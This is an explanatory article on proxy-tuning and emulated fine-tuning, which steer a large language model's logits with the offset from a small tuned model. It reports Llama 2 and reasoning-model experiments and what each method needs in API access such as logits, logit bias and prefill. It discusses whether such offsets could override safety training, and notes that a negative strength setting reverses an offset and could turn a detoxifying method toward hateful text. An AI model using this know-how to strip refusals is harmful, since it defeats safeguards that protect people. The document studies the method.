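# Customising proprietary language models with small tuned models, and what it means for safety

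## How a language model can be customised from outside

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developing a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the companies that do this, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly keep their models private. Customers send text in and get text back. Many of them want a slightly different model, such as one that can answer questions about their own documents or last month's news.

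People usually customise a language model by changing the text that goes into it or by changing the model itself. They can also leave the model as it is and alter its predictions while it writes. To do this, someone tunes a small model, works out how the tuning changed its predictions, and adds the same change to the predictions of a much larger model. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, named this proxy-tuning and proposed it for models that are too expensive to tune or whose owners do not share them. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a refusal is a series of predictions like any other output, which raises the question of whether someone could use proxy-tuning to override it.

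### Tokens, logits and the softmax function

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives "apple" as an example of a single token and splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. Developers set it before training, along with the tokenizer, a small program that translates between text and tokens. Some tokens are special markers, such as one that signals the end of the text.

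Proxy-tuning adds one model's predictions to another's, so the small model must share the large model's vocabulary, though the two need not come from the same family. Liu and colleagues point out that companies often publish the tokenizer even when they keep the model private, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, which makes this requirement easier to meet.

Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes the last steps. The network condenses the text into a list of numbers (about 4,096 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, by the paper's estimate), then multiplies that list by a large matrix with one row per token to produce the logits. OpenAI's vocabularies have more than 100,000 tokens, so the model computes more than 100,000 logits each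 time it predicts a token.

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the whole set into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{|V|} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose a vocabulary held only "yes", "no" and "maybe", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Adding 2 to the logit of "maybe" and applying softmax again changes the probabilities to 42, 16 and 42 per cent. "Maybe" is now nearly five times as likely, although the network that produced the logits is unchanged. Proxy-tuning adjusts the logits of the whole vocabulary in this way at every step, and takes the amounts to add from the small model.

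Adding the same number to every logit has no effect, since it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Only the differences between logits count. This has a practical consequence for anyone working from outside, because many services that share any scores at all return log probabilities, and taking the logarithm of the formula gives

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_{j=1}^{|V|} e^{z_j}$$

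The term on the right is the same for every token, so adding an adjustment and applying softmax again gives the same result whether you start from a complete list of log probabilities or of logits.

The software then picks a token, either by always taking the likeliest one or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. Before applying softmax, it can divide the logits by a setting called temperature, as *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) describes, so a low temperature favours the leading tokens. (At a temperature of 0.5, "yes" in the first example rises from 67 to 87 per cent.) The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the end marker comes up or the answer reaches a length limit. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds. Researchers call this phase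 decoding time, to distinguish it from training. In each round, an outside program with access to the logits could intervene before the software picks a token.

### Base models, tuned models and safety training

The logits depend on the text and on the model's weights, the learned numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages in which developers train these weights. The first, pre-training, exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has learned to predict text and little else. If someone types in a question, it may well continue with more questions, as if the text were a list of exam problems.

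Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward the kinds of output that people prefer and penalise others. Both methods adjust the weights and need much less computing power than pre-training. Some developers release both the base model and the post-trained version. Meta's Llama 2 family, on which Liu and colleagues ran most of their experiments, includes base and chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

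Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers can leave it out, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists the resulting "helpful-only" versions among the things a developer can give to outside testers. Testers want them because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. A model that declines to explain something may still hold the information, and its safety training may only have made a refusal far more likely than an explanation.

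Companies also use separate programs to filter out harmful requests and answers. These filters work only if whoever runs the model uses them. Safety training changes the model's weights, so its effects are copied along with them. This is why it is the safeguard at issue when a model leaves its developer's servers.

### Four levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort access into black-box (the user can send queries and read answers), grey-box (the user can also see some of the internals) and white-box (the user can see everything, including the internal signals used in training). They wrote for safety testers, for whom grey-box can be a broad category that includes log probabilities, logits and even fine-tuning on the tester's own data. Whether proxy-tuning works at all depends on which kind of grey-box access the user has, so a finer scale helps.

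When a service returns only finished text, without probabilities, a user can still estimate them by asking the same thing many times and counting how often each token appears. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) mentions this fallback and its inefficiency. Rare tokens require many samples. A token with a probability of one in a thousand appears about once in a thousand tries, and the user would have to start counting again for the next position in the answer.

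Some services return **log probabilities for a few top tokens** at each position in the answer. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* gives a maximum of 20 and notes that support for such settings can differ between models. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 may cover most of the probability, since a few tokens often dominate, but they may omit the one that matters. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes this problem for a method that compares a model before and after fine-tuning to find out what the tuning was for. If a service returns only five tokens per position, the lists from the two versions may hardly overlap. Applying an offset from a small tuned model is limited in the same way, because if tuning would promote a token that is missing from the large model's list, there is no score to add the offset to.

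With access to the **full next-token distribution**, the user gets a logit or log probability for every token in the vocabulary at every step. Standard proxy-tuning assumes this access, but few commercial services have offered it. Finlayson and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that full outputs are large and expensive to send. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and four bytes per number, they take up 400 kilobytes per generated token, or 200 megabytes for a 500-token answer. The other is that full outputs contain a lot of information about a model, and a competitor could use them to train its own model, which is called distillation.

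Whoever holds a model's weights can run it on their own machines, compute every logit, and retrain it. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, whose developer has released the weights for download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading proprietary ones. Developers cannot recall open-weight models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users can more easily remove the safeguards and can run the models where nobody is monitoring.

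### Prefill and logit bias

Those levels describe what a user can read, not what a user can put in, and a company may allow one without the other. *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024) calls these "read access" and "write access" to the logits. In its survey of services, which is now out of date, GPT-4 allowed both, with probabilities for the top five tokens, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 allowed neither.

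Logit bias lets a user adjust a model's logits. The user lists some tokens with a number for each, and the service adds those numbers to the tokens' logits before it picks the next token. OpenAI accepts values from -100 to 100. A value between -1 and 1 slightly changes a token's chances, while a value near -100 should ban the token and one near 100 should force it. A customer could use this to keep a rival's brand name out of an advertisement. Logit bias is less flexible than an offset from a small model, because the user sets the numbers once for the whole request, whereas the offset is recalculated for each token from all the text so far.

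Prefill lets the user write the beginning of the model's answer, which the model then continues. In an example from Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour and starts the reply by saying that it has none but would pick green "because", leaving Claude to give the reason. More practical uses include starting the answer with an opening brace so that the model produces structured data straight away. Anthropic did not offer prefill together with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons at length before it answers. Claude models from version 4.6 on do not accept prefill at all, as Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) warned developers.

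Proxy-tuning requires a way to continue a partial answer. A program on the customer's side chooses each token, then must send the unfinished answer back to the large model to get scores for the next one. If the service doesn't allow this, the program can steer only the first token. Liu and colleagues hit this limit with GPT-3.5, whose service always began a new turn in the conversation. Someone who runs an open-weight model doesn't have this problem, because they can both read the scores and continue a partial answer.

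### Who might want to customise a model, and how they usually do it

A developer has the weights, the training data and the means to retrain, so it would use a decoding-time method mostly to save money or time. A cloud company may host a model that another firm developed. Anthropic's Claude, for example, is available both from Anthropic and through Amazon's cloud, and according to Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)*, such partners set their own retirement dates for models. Whether a host may inspect or alter a model depends on its agreement with the developer. A paying customer gets only what the service returns. A user of an open-weight model is technically in nearly the same position as its developer, but with less hardware.

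Most customers first try prompting, which means writing better instructions and including examples. A good prompt can come close to the effect of tuning, but long prompts add computation to every request and use up the limited amount of text a model can take in. The next step is retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Retrieval suits facts that change often.

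The provider can also fine-tune a model for the customer. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains an adapted copy on its own machines, and the customer uses that copy without holding its weights. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, runs such a service for its own Nova models and an older Claude Haiku model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026) describes a similar service for models such as Qwen, whose weights are public.

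This last route is becoming less available. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, in May 2026 the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. From 6 January 2027, even active customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs. Models they have already tuned will keep running only until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on.

Tuning a very large model is expensive, even for people who have its weights. It can also damage what the model already knows, and Liu and colleagues hoped that guiding the model at decoding time would preserve more of that knowledge. A small tuned model is cheap to make, and its maker keeps it. It can steer several larger models if they share its vocabulary, and its owner can adjust its influence or switch it off without retraining anything.

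All of that would appeal to a hospital adapting a model to its records, and equally to someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse requests. How much this matters for safety depends on who has the access these methods need, and on what happens to a large model's safety training when someone adds a small model's changes to the large model's predictions.

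## Proxy-tuning Llama 2 with a 7-billion-parameter model

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) introduced the arithmetic behind proxy-tuning in *DExperts*, about three years before the method had that name. They used it to keep GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with public weights, from writing abusive text. They tuned one GPT-2 model, the expert, on about 1.4 million harmless online comments and another, the anti-expert, on about 160,000 toxic ones. As an untuned GPT-2 generated text, they subtracted the anti-expert's logits from the expert's and added twice the difference to the untuned model's own logits, which made tokens that the anti-expert favoured less likely.

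Without steering, GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 52 per cent of the prompts, according to an automatic classifier. Steering cut this to between 12 and 13 per cent, and the smallest tuned models did as well as the largest. Tuning on only about 650 comments, which took three minutes, still reduced toxicity to roughly the level of the best rival method. Steering also cut the figure from 52 to 11 per cent for GPT-3 Ada, a proprietary model whose service returned the top 100 log probabilities at the time.

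Proxy-tuning, from a 2024 paper with the same lead author, Alisa Liu, replaces the two models tuned in opposite directions with two versions of a single small model, one from before tuning and one from after. The difference between the two versions reflects whatever the tuning did, whether that was teaching the model to chat, to write code or to refuse.

### The equation

At each step, a program runs the large model, the small tuned model and the small untuned model on the same text and combines their logits as follows:

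$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[\, s_{\text{large}} + (s_{\text{tuned}} - s_{\text{untuned}}) \,\big]$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, $x_t$ is the next token, and each $s$ is one model's list of logits. The part in round brackets is the offset. All three models receive the chosen token before the next step.

Suppose a large base model is completing the sentence "If you swallow a watermelon seed, it will", and only three tokens are possible. The numbers below are invented.

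| | "grow" | "pass" | "hurt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model's logits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Large model's probabilities | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Small tuned model's logits | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Small untuned model's logits | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Offset | -1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Large model's logits plus offset | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| New probabilities | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.07 |

The large model has learned a folk belief along with the facts, and on its own it would probably write "grow". Adding the offset makes "pass" the most likely token by a wide margin.

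The new probability of "pass" is higher than either the large model (0.24) or the small tuned model (0.58) would give it alone. The *DExperts* paper includes a second form of the equation that helps to explain this. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the result is proportional to

$$p_{\text{large}} \times \frac{p_{\text{tuned}}}{p_{\text{untuned}}}$$

Tuning raised the small model's probability for "pass" from 0.10 to 0.58, a factor of 5.8. The program multiplies the large model's probability for "pass", 0.24, by the same factor, multiplies the probability of every other token by its own factor, and rescales the results to add up to one. The large model's final probability for "pass" is higher than the small tuned model's because it started higher than the small untuned model's.

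Regrouping the terms as $s_{\text{tuned}} + (s_{\text{large}} - s_{\text{untuned}})$ gives the same numbers, but describes a small tuned model with the benefits of a larger model's pre-training added. If those benefits are slight for some task, the sum should do little better than the small tuned model alone.

### Turning a base model into a chat model

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues used two versions of Llama 2 (2023) with 7 billion parameters, or weights, to steer the 13B and 70B base models. The chat version was the small tuned model, and the base version was the small untuned model. They compared the results with Meta's own chat models at 13B and 70B.

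They used four sets of test questions:

- AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended requests. GPT-4 judged whether each answer beat one from an older OpenAI model.
- GSM consists of arithmetic word problems.
- ToxiGen gives the model a list of hateful statements about a demographic group and asks it to complete the list. A good model declines, and a classifier measures how often the output is toxic.
- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that often invite a popular misconception. The researchers ran it both as multiple choice and with free answers, which had to be true and informative to count.

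The table gives the scores at 70B, in per cent. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows the share of the gap between the base model and the 70B chat model that proxy-tuning closed.

| Test | 70B base | 7B chat alone | 70B base plus offset | 70B chat | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, wins | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97 |
| GSM, correct | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53 |
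| ToxiGen, toxic (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65 |
| TruthfulQA, free answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121 |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed an average of 91 per cent of the gap at 13B and 88 per cent at 70B (87 per cent using the rounded scores in the table). The 70B average is raised by a score of 121 per cent on free-answer TruthfulQA. Without that test, the average of the other four is 79 per cent. On GSM, the arithmetic test, the method closed only about half the gap at 70B, compared with 77 per cent at 13B.

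The starting point was very low, too. Asked to name actors who began on Broadway, the 13B base model repeated the question until it reached the length limit. It answered a word problem about duck eggs with "$16", while the steered version worked through the steps and reached the correct $18. Much of the gap therefore reflects whether a model attempts an answer at all, which the 7B chat model already does. By the same calculation, the 7B chat model alone would close 76 per cent of the gap, and adding the 70B model raises that to 87 per cent. At 70B, the steered model matched or beat the small one on every test, but the gain from adding the large model is much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

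On free-answer TruthfulQA, the proxy-tuned 70B model gave true answers 92.3 per cent of the time, against 85.8 per cent for the directly tuned 70B chat model, and was almost as informative. Liu and colleagues take this as support for their hope that proxy-tuning preserves more knowledge, but the 7B chat model also beat the 70B chat model on this test, so the small model already had part of the advantage on its own. On similar questions in multiple-choice form, the 70B chat model scored nine points higher.

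The three models also received slightly different prompts. The chat model's prompts included its special markers around the instruction and, for TruthfulQA, a system message asking for safe and honest answers. The base models' prompts included neither. Liu and colleagues found that this message greatly improves the chat models' scores, so the offset on TruthfulQA probably included some of the message's effect as well as the effect of tuning.

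The ToxiGen result is the most relevant to safety training. The 70B base model, which had no safety training, produced toxic output about two-thirds of the time. Adding the offset reduced that to zero. In one example, the steered 13B model replied that it could not "agree with or promote such harmful and discriminatory beliefs". The offset transferred these refusals from the 7B chat model.

### Code and single tasks

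Liu and colleagues next tried to adapt the base models to programming. They used CodeLlama-7B-Python as the small tuned model, a version of Llama 2 7B that Meta had trained further on general code and then on Python. They tested on CodexEval, a set of 164 tasks that each involve writing a short Python function, and on 200 problems from DS-1000, a collection of data-science questions from a programming forum. A model passed a problem if at least one of ten attempts worked.

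Steering with CodeLlama 7B raised the 70B model's score on CodexEval from 62.0 to 70.7 per cent. CodeLlama 7B scored 68.9 per cent by itself, and the directly tuned 70B model scored 89.2 per cent. On DS-1000, the steered 70B model scored 50.6 per cent, below CodeLlama 7B's 53.6 per cent. The steered 13B model scored lower than CodeLlama 7B on both tests. Anyone who wanted a coding assistant from this set of models but could not tune the large one would have done about as well or better by running CodeLlama 7B alone.

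Liu and colleagues explain this using the second way of grouping the equation. A larger base model has more general knowledge, but this may add little to a small model already trained heavily in one field. The directly tuned 70B model shows that size does help with code if the large model is itself trained on code.

Tuning for a single task worked better. The researchers trained the 7B base model on about 88,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, and separately on the 7,500 GSM training problems. They also tuned the 13B and 70B models directly for comparison.

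| Test | 70B base | 7B tuned alone | 70B base plus offset | 70B tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| GSM | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |

Proxy-tuning closed 98 per cent of the gap on trivia and 76 per cent on arithmetic. Trivia depends heavily on stored facts, and a 70B base model has more of them than a 7B one, so the small model mainly had to supply the form of the answer. The gain on trivia depended on the larger size. At 13B, the steered model scored 55.9 per cent, practically the same as the 7B model alone.

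The GSM training solutions end with four hash symbols followed by the final number, a convention that a base model would be very unlikely to follow. More than 99.7 per cent of the steered models' answers followed it, so an offset can lift a token from near the bottom of the large model's list to the top. *DExperts* deliberately prevented this. Its program first cut the untuned model's list down to the likelier tokens and applied the offset only to those. This kept the text fluent, but steering could never introduce a token that the untuned model had rated very unlikely. Working from only a short list of top tokens imposes the same limit.

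### Which tokens change, and by how much

Liu and colleagues compared the 13B base model's token probabilities with and without the offset. In answers to TruthfulQA, the tokens that gained most included "Here", "Additionally" and "While", as well as tokens that usually appeared in phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". Refusals often begin with "I cannot provide", so the offset also carries over a tendency to refuse.

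Liu and colleagues analysed the two sides of each equation in the arithmetic problems separately. Writing the left side (say, 16 - 3) means deciding what to calculate, while the right side has only one correct value. The offset raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left and 0.056 on the right. They take this as a sign that tuning for chat mostly affects reasoning and style and adds little knowledge. This fits the trivia result, where the large model supplied the facts.

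The offset leaves most tokens unchanged. It changed the 13B model's first choice for between 13.5 per cent of tokens (on GSM) and 24.6 per cent (on ToxiGen), most often at the start of an answer. Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, found something similar in newer models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. When they fed a trained 32B model's solutions to its base version one token at a time, the base version would have chosen the same next token more than 95 per cent of the time. The exceptions tended to be words that mark a change of approach, such as "instead", or the start of a check.

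Liu and colleagues tried applying the offset to only the first few tokens and then letting the large model continue alone, which could save compute. They had limited success because the base model tended to repeat itself endlessly.

### The strength setting

The program can multiply the offset by a number, usually written α, before adding it:

$$s_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(s_{\text{tuned}} - s_{\text{untuned}})$$

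At α = 0 the large model runs as normal, and α = 1 gives the standard equation. In the watermelon example, the probability of "pass" is 0.56 at α = 0.5, 0.82 at α = 1 and 0.98 at α = 2.

Liu and colleagues kept α at 1 in their main experiments and then varied it from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA. Higher values made the steered model's answers steadily more truthful. Informativeness peaked at 0.4 and then declined, perhaps because too much influence from the chat model makes the steered model decline to answer more often. A user can adjust α to balance truthfulness and informativeness for a given task.

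Later work suggests the exact value matters little within a moderate range. Ouyang and colleagues got good results on a set of mathematics problems with values from 0.3 to 1.5. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, found that 1 worked best and used it for every model and test.

α can also be negative, which reverses the effect of the offset. At -1, "grow" rises to 0.95 in the watermelon example and "pass" falls to 0.02. The *DExperts* researchers made use of this with two GPT-2 models that they had tuned on positive and negative film reviews. They started with prompts that GPT-2 continued in a positive tone half the time. With α at 3.2, 94 per cent of the continuations were positive. With α at -3.2 and the same two small models, 4 per cent were. The text became less fluent in both cases. They warned that people could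 use a method for removing toxic language to produce hateful text automatically, and nothing in the equation stands in the way of that.

### Newer models and reasoning

Llama 2 is now an old model, and the tests were short. In 2025 several groups tried the same equation on the harder task of making a large base model reason at length, checking its work and trying other approaches before it answers. Developers usually train models to do this with expensive reinforcement learning. *ProxyThinker* (2025) applied the equation to models that take images as well as text.

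Zhang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a 1.5B reasoning model. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the large model scored 14.6 per cent and the small one 16.2 per cent. Together they scored 22.5 per cent. A 32B model that DeepSeek had tuned directly for reasoning scored 45.8 per cent. Over six tests in mathematics, science and coding, the method closed about 30 per cent of the gap between Qwen2.5-32B and the DeepSeek model, and 45 per cent of the gap to another model that had trained on only 1,000 examples. The steered model backtracked and verified its results, which the base model hardly ever did. Forcing the model to write more by inserting the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop mostly produced repetition.

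In that experiment the large model was 21 times the size of the small one. Ouyang and colleagues varied this ratio and tested the results on six sets of mathematics problems. When a 14B pair steered a 32B model, it recovered 85 per cent of the improvement that reinforcement learning would have produced. A 7B pair recovered 63 per cent with the 32B model, but 84 per cent with a 14B model. They suggested that a large difference in ability may make steering less effective. If this holds more widely, it limits what someone with a very small model could do to a frontier system.

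Part of the problem may be that people train the small model alone, while proxy-tuning uses it only as one term in a sum. *CPT* (2024), short for "consistent proxy tuning", describes a way to train it as part of that sum. The large model and the small untuned model stay frozen while training adjusts the small tuned model until the combined prediction is right. Zhang and colleagues tried a related idea, training their small model on 10,000 pairs of answers in which either it or the large model had made a mistake. This raised the average improvement over the large model from 21.5 to 24.2 per cent, with gains in mathematics and a slight loss in coding. Both methods tie the small model to one large model and require that model's outputs during training.

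### What it costs to train and run

Proxy-tuning saves a lot of training time when the large model is much bigger than the small one. Liu and colleagues compared full tuning of the 7B model with LoRA, a popular method that saves computing resources by freezing a model's own weights and training a small set of added ones. On the same four graphics processors (GPUs), tuning the 7B model on the trivia questions took 30 hours, while LoRA on the 70B model took 459 hours (about 19 days), or 15 times as long. The ratio was the same for GSM. LoRA on the 13B model took only 1.1 to 1.5 times as long as tuning the 7B model.

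LoRA usually performed better than proxy-tuning. At 70B, LoRA scored 75.3 per cent on trivia and 63.0 per cent on GSM, while proxy-tuning scored 62.7 per cent and 53.9 per cent. Proxy-tuning did better only on GSM at 13B. However, LoRA requires the large model's weights and enough hardware to load and train it.

Proxy-tuning takes more computation every time the model runs, because three models have to process the text. Liu and colleagues timed 512-token answers with the models running one after another. An answer took 42 seconds instead of 16 at 13B (about 2.5 times as long) and 88 seconds instead of 56 at 70B (1.6 times as long). Over all the lengths they tried, the slowdown averaged about 2.4 times at 13B and 1.5 times at 70B. Two 7B models add proportionally less computation to a 70B model than to a 13B model, so the relative slowdown should keep shrinking as large models grow.

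Smaller helper models reduce the slowdown further. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the two 1.5B models slowed the 32B model by about a quarter, from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second, and all three fitted on the two GPUs the large model already needed. The models don't depend on each other within a step, so they can also run at the same time on separate hardware. Liu and colleagues' trial version of this ran about as fast as a directly tuned model but used three GPUs instead of one.

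### Models with different vocabularies

The models in these experiments share a vocabulary, as the equation requires, because all Llama 2 models use the same one and CodeLlama inherited it. Unrelated models usually have different tokens and split words differently, so after the same number of tokens, one may be halfway through "unbelievable" when the other has finished it.

A rough solution is to match each token in one vocabulary with the most similarly spelled token in the other. Zhang and colleagues matched the tokens once, before running the models, and used their Qwen-based small model to steer large models from Meta, the Allen Institute for AI and LG. All three large models improved on 500 mathematics problems, one by 26 percentage points. But the matching is approximate and can distort the predictions.

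*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the matching. Computers store text as bytes, which have only 256 possible values. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually three. If each model predicted the next byte instead of the next token, all the models would share a vocabulary of 256 entries, plus a few special markers.

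Predicting the next byte with a model that works in tokens takes some care, because text can break off in the middle of a token. After "Hello wor", a person expects "ld", but a small model called OLMo 2 gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005, because " world" was always a single token in its training text. If the program goes back to "Hello" and computes the probability of " world" instead, the result is 0.03, about 60 times higher.

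Hayase and colleagues' program, ByteSampler, therefore considers every way the tokenizer could have divided a text that begins with the characters so far, including those in which the last token extends past those characters. It computes the model's probability for each, groups them by the next byte, and adds up the probabilities in each group. The number of ways to divide a text grows exponentially with its length, but a tokenizer always divides a given text the same way, so ByteSampler can discard nearly all of them. In the researchers' measurements, handling a broken-off text this way required less than one extra token of computation on average. The method in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024), which has the same aim, required about 49, or 2 if it reused earlier results.

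Once all three models predict bytes, proxy-tuning works as before. Hayase and colleagues used the 1B base and instruction-tuned versions of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 to steer Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B base | OLMo 2 1B tuned alone | Llama 3.1 8B plus offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K (the same arithmetic set as GSM) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
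| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

On arithmetic and general knowledge, the combination scored far higher than either the large base model or the small tuned model alone. On open-ended requests it only matched the small tuned model, so the large model added no measurable benefit. The base model's MMLU score is close to chance for a four-option test, which again suggests that much of the gain came from getting the model to answer in a usable form.

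Generating text byte by byte is slower than generating it token by token. Llama 3.1 8B, running alone, took 13.7 seconds to generate 512 bytes instead of 2.85, because the model has to run once per byte and an average token is about five bytes long. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities* mentions that predicting in the largest set of tokens that all the models share could be faster.

ByteSampler supports the tokenizers of many open-weight model families, including Llama 3 and 4, Qwen, several DeepSeek models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, but not those of Google's Gemma or Moonshot's Kimi K2. Like standard proxy-tuning, it needs each model's probabilities for its entire vocabulary, and it sometimes needs them for several versions of the same text.

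## Emulated fine-tuning: why a small model's changes carry over, and when they do not

Liu and colleagues supported proxy-tuning mostly with test scores. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, had already derived the same equation from a theory of what tuning does to a model. They called the method emulated fine-tuning because the combined predictions approximate those of a large model tuned directly. The theory explains what the offset represents and what must be true for a small model's offset to suit a large model. Later experiments have found cases where this isn't true.

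### The reward hidden in a tuned model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model trained on reward alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its base version. For a prompt $x$, tuning then looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

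Here $y$ is a complete answer, $r(x,y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the base model's. It is zero when the two are identical.

Earlier researchers had found the exact solution to this problem:

$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

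The ideal tuned model's probability for each answer is the base model's probability multiplied by a factor that rises with the reward, then divided by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. We can check this by writing out the KL term and collecting everything under one logarithm, which turns the quantity to maximise into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{tuned}})$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the maximum is where the KL divergence is zero, which happens when $\pi = \pi_{\text{tuned}}$.

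Suppose a base model has three possible answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta$ at 1, the ideal tuned model gives them probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. With $\beta$ at 0.5, moving away from the base model is penalised less, and the probabilities become 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66.

Anyone who has both versions of a model can run the formula backwards and recover the reward:

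$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it does not affect how the answers rank. The remaining term is the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the base model's, which Mitchell and colleagues call the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that tuning made more likely.

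This works for any tuned model, even one tuned without reinforcement learning, because there is always some reward for which that model would be the optimal solution. But the formula also assigns a reward to a badly tuned model, so it can't show that the reward is a good one.

### Applying the reward to a larger base model

The next step is to keep the small model's implicit reward and replace the small base model with a large one:

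$$\pi_{\text{combined}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z'(x)}\;\pi_{\text{large}}(y \mid x)\;\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{untuned}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is the product form of proxy-tuning, applied to whole answers. The strength setting α multiplies the implicit reward, which has the same effect as dividing the penalty $\beta$ by α, so an α of 2 imitates tuning with half the penalty.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model correctly answers with a city but can't identify the right one. The small base model spreads its probability over two cities and his year of birth. The difference between the two small models is a preference for places over dates. The large base model can produce the right city but could just as easily give the year. Applying the small models' preference to it steers it to the right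 city.

Emulated fine-tuning takes knowledge from the large model's pre-training and behaviour from the small model's tuning. It assumes that the two can be separated cleanly, so that the reward recovered from a small model is also the right one for a large model.

### What the token-by-token shortcut gives up

Computing $Z'(x)$ is infeasible because it is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token answers. Mitchell and colleagues therefore apply the formula to one token at a time and rescale over the vocabulary at each step, as proxy-tuning does.

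When all the models are the same size, this shortcut is exact because the base model cancels out, leaving the tuned model. With a larger base model, the two calculations can differ. In a simple example, each answer has two tokens. The first commits the answer to approach A or approach B, and the second is a right or wrong conclusion. The large model is equally likely to start with either approach, and it reaches the right conclusion 90 per cent of the time after A and 10 per cent after B. Tuning raised the small model's chance of a right conclusion from 50 to 90 per cent after either approach and did not change its first-token probabilities.

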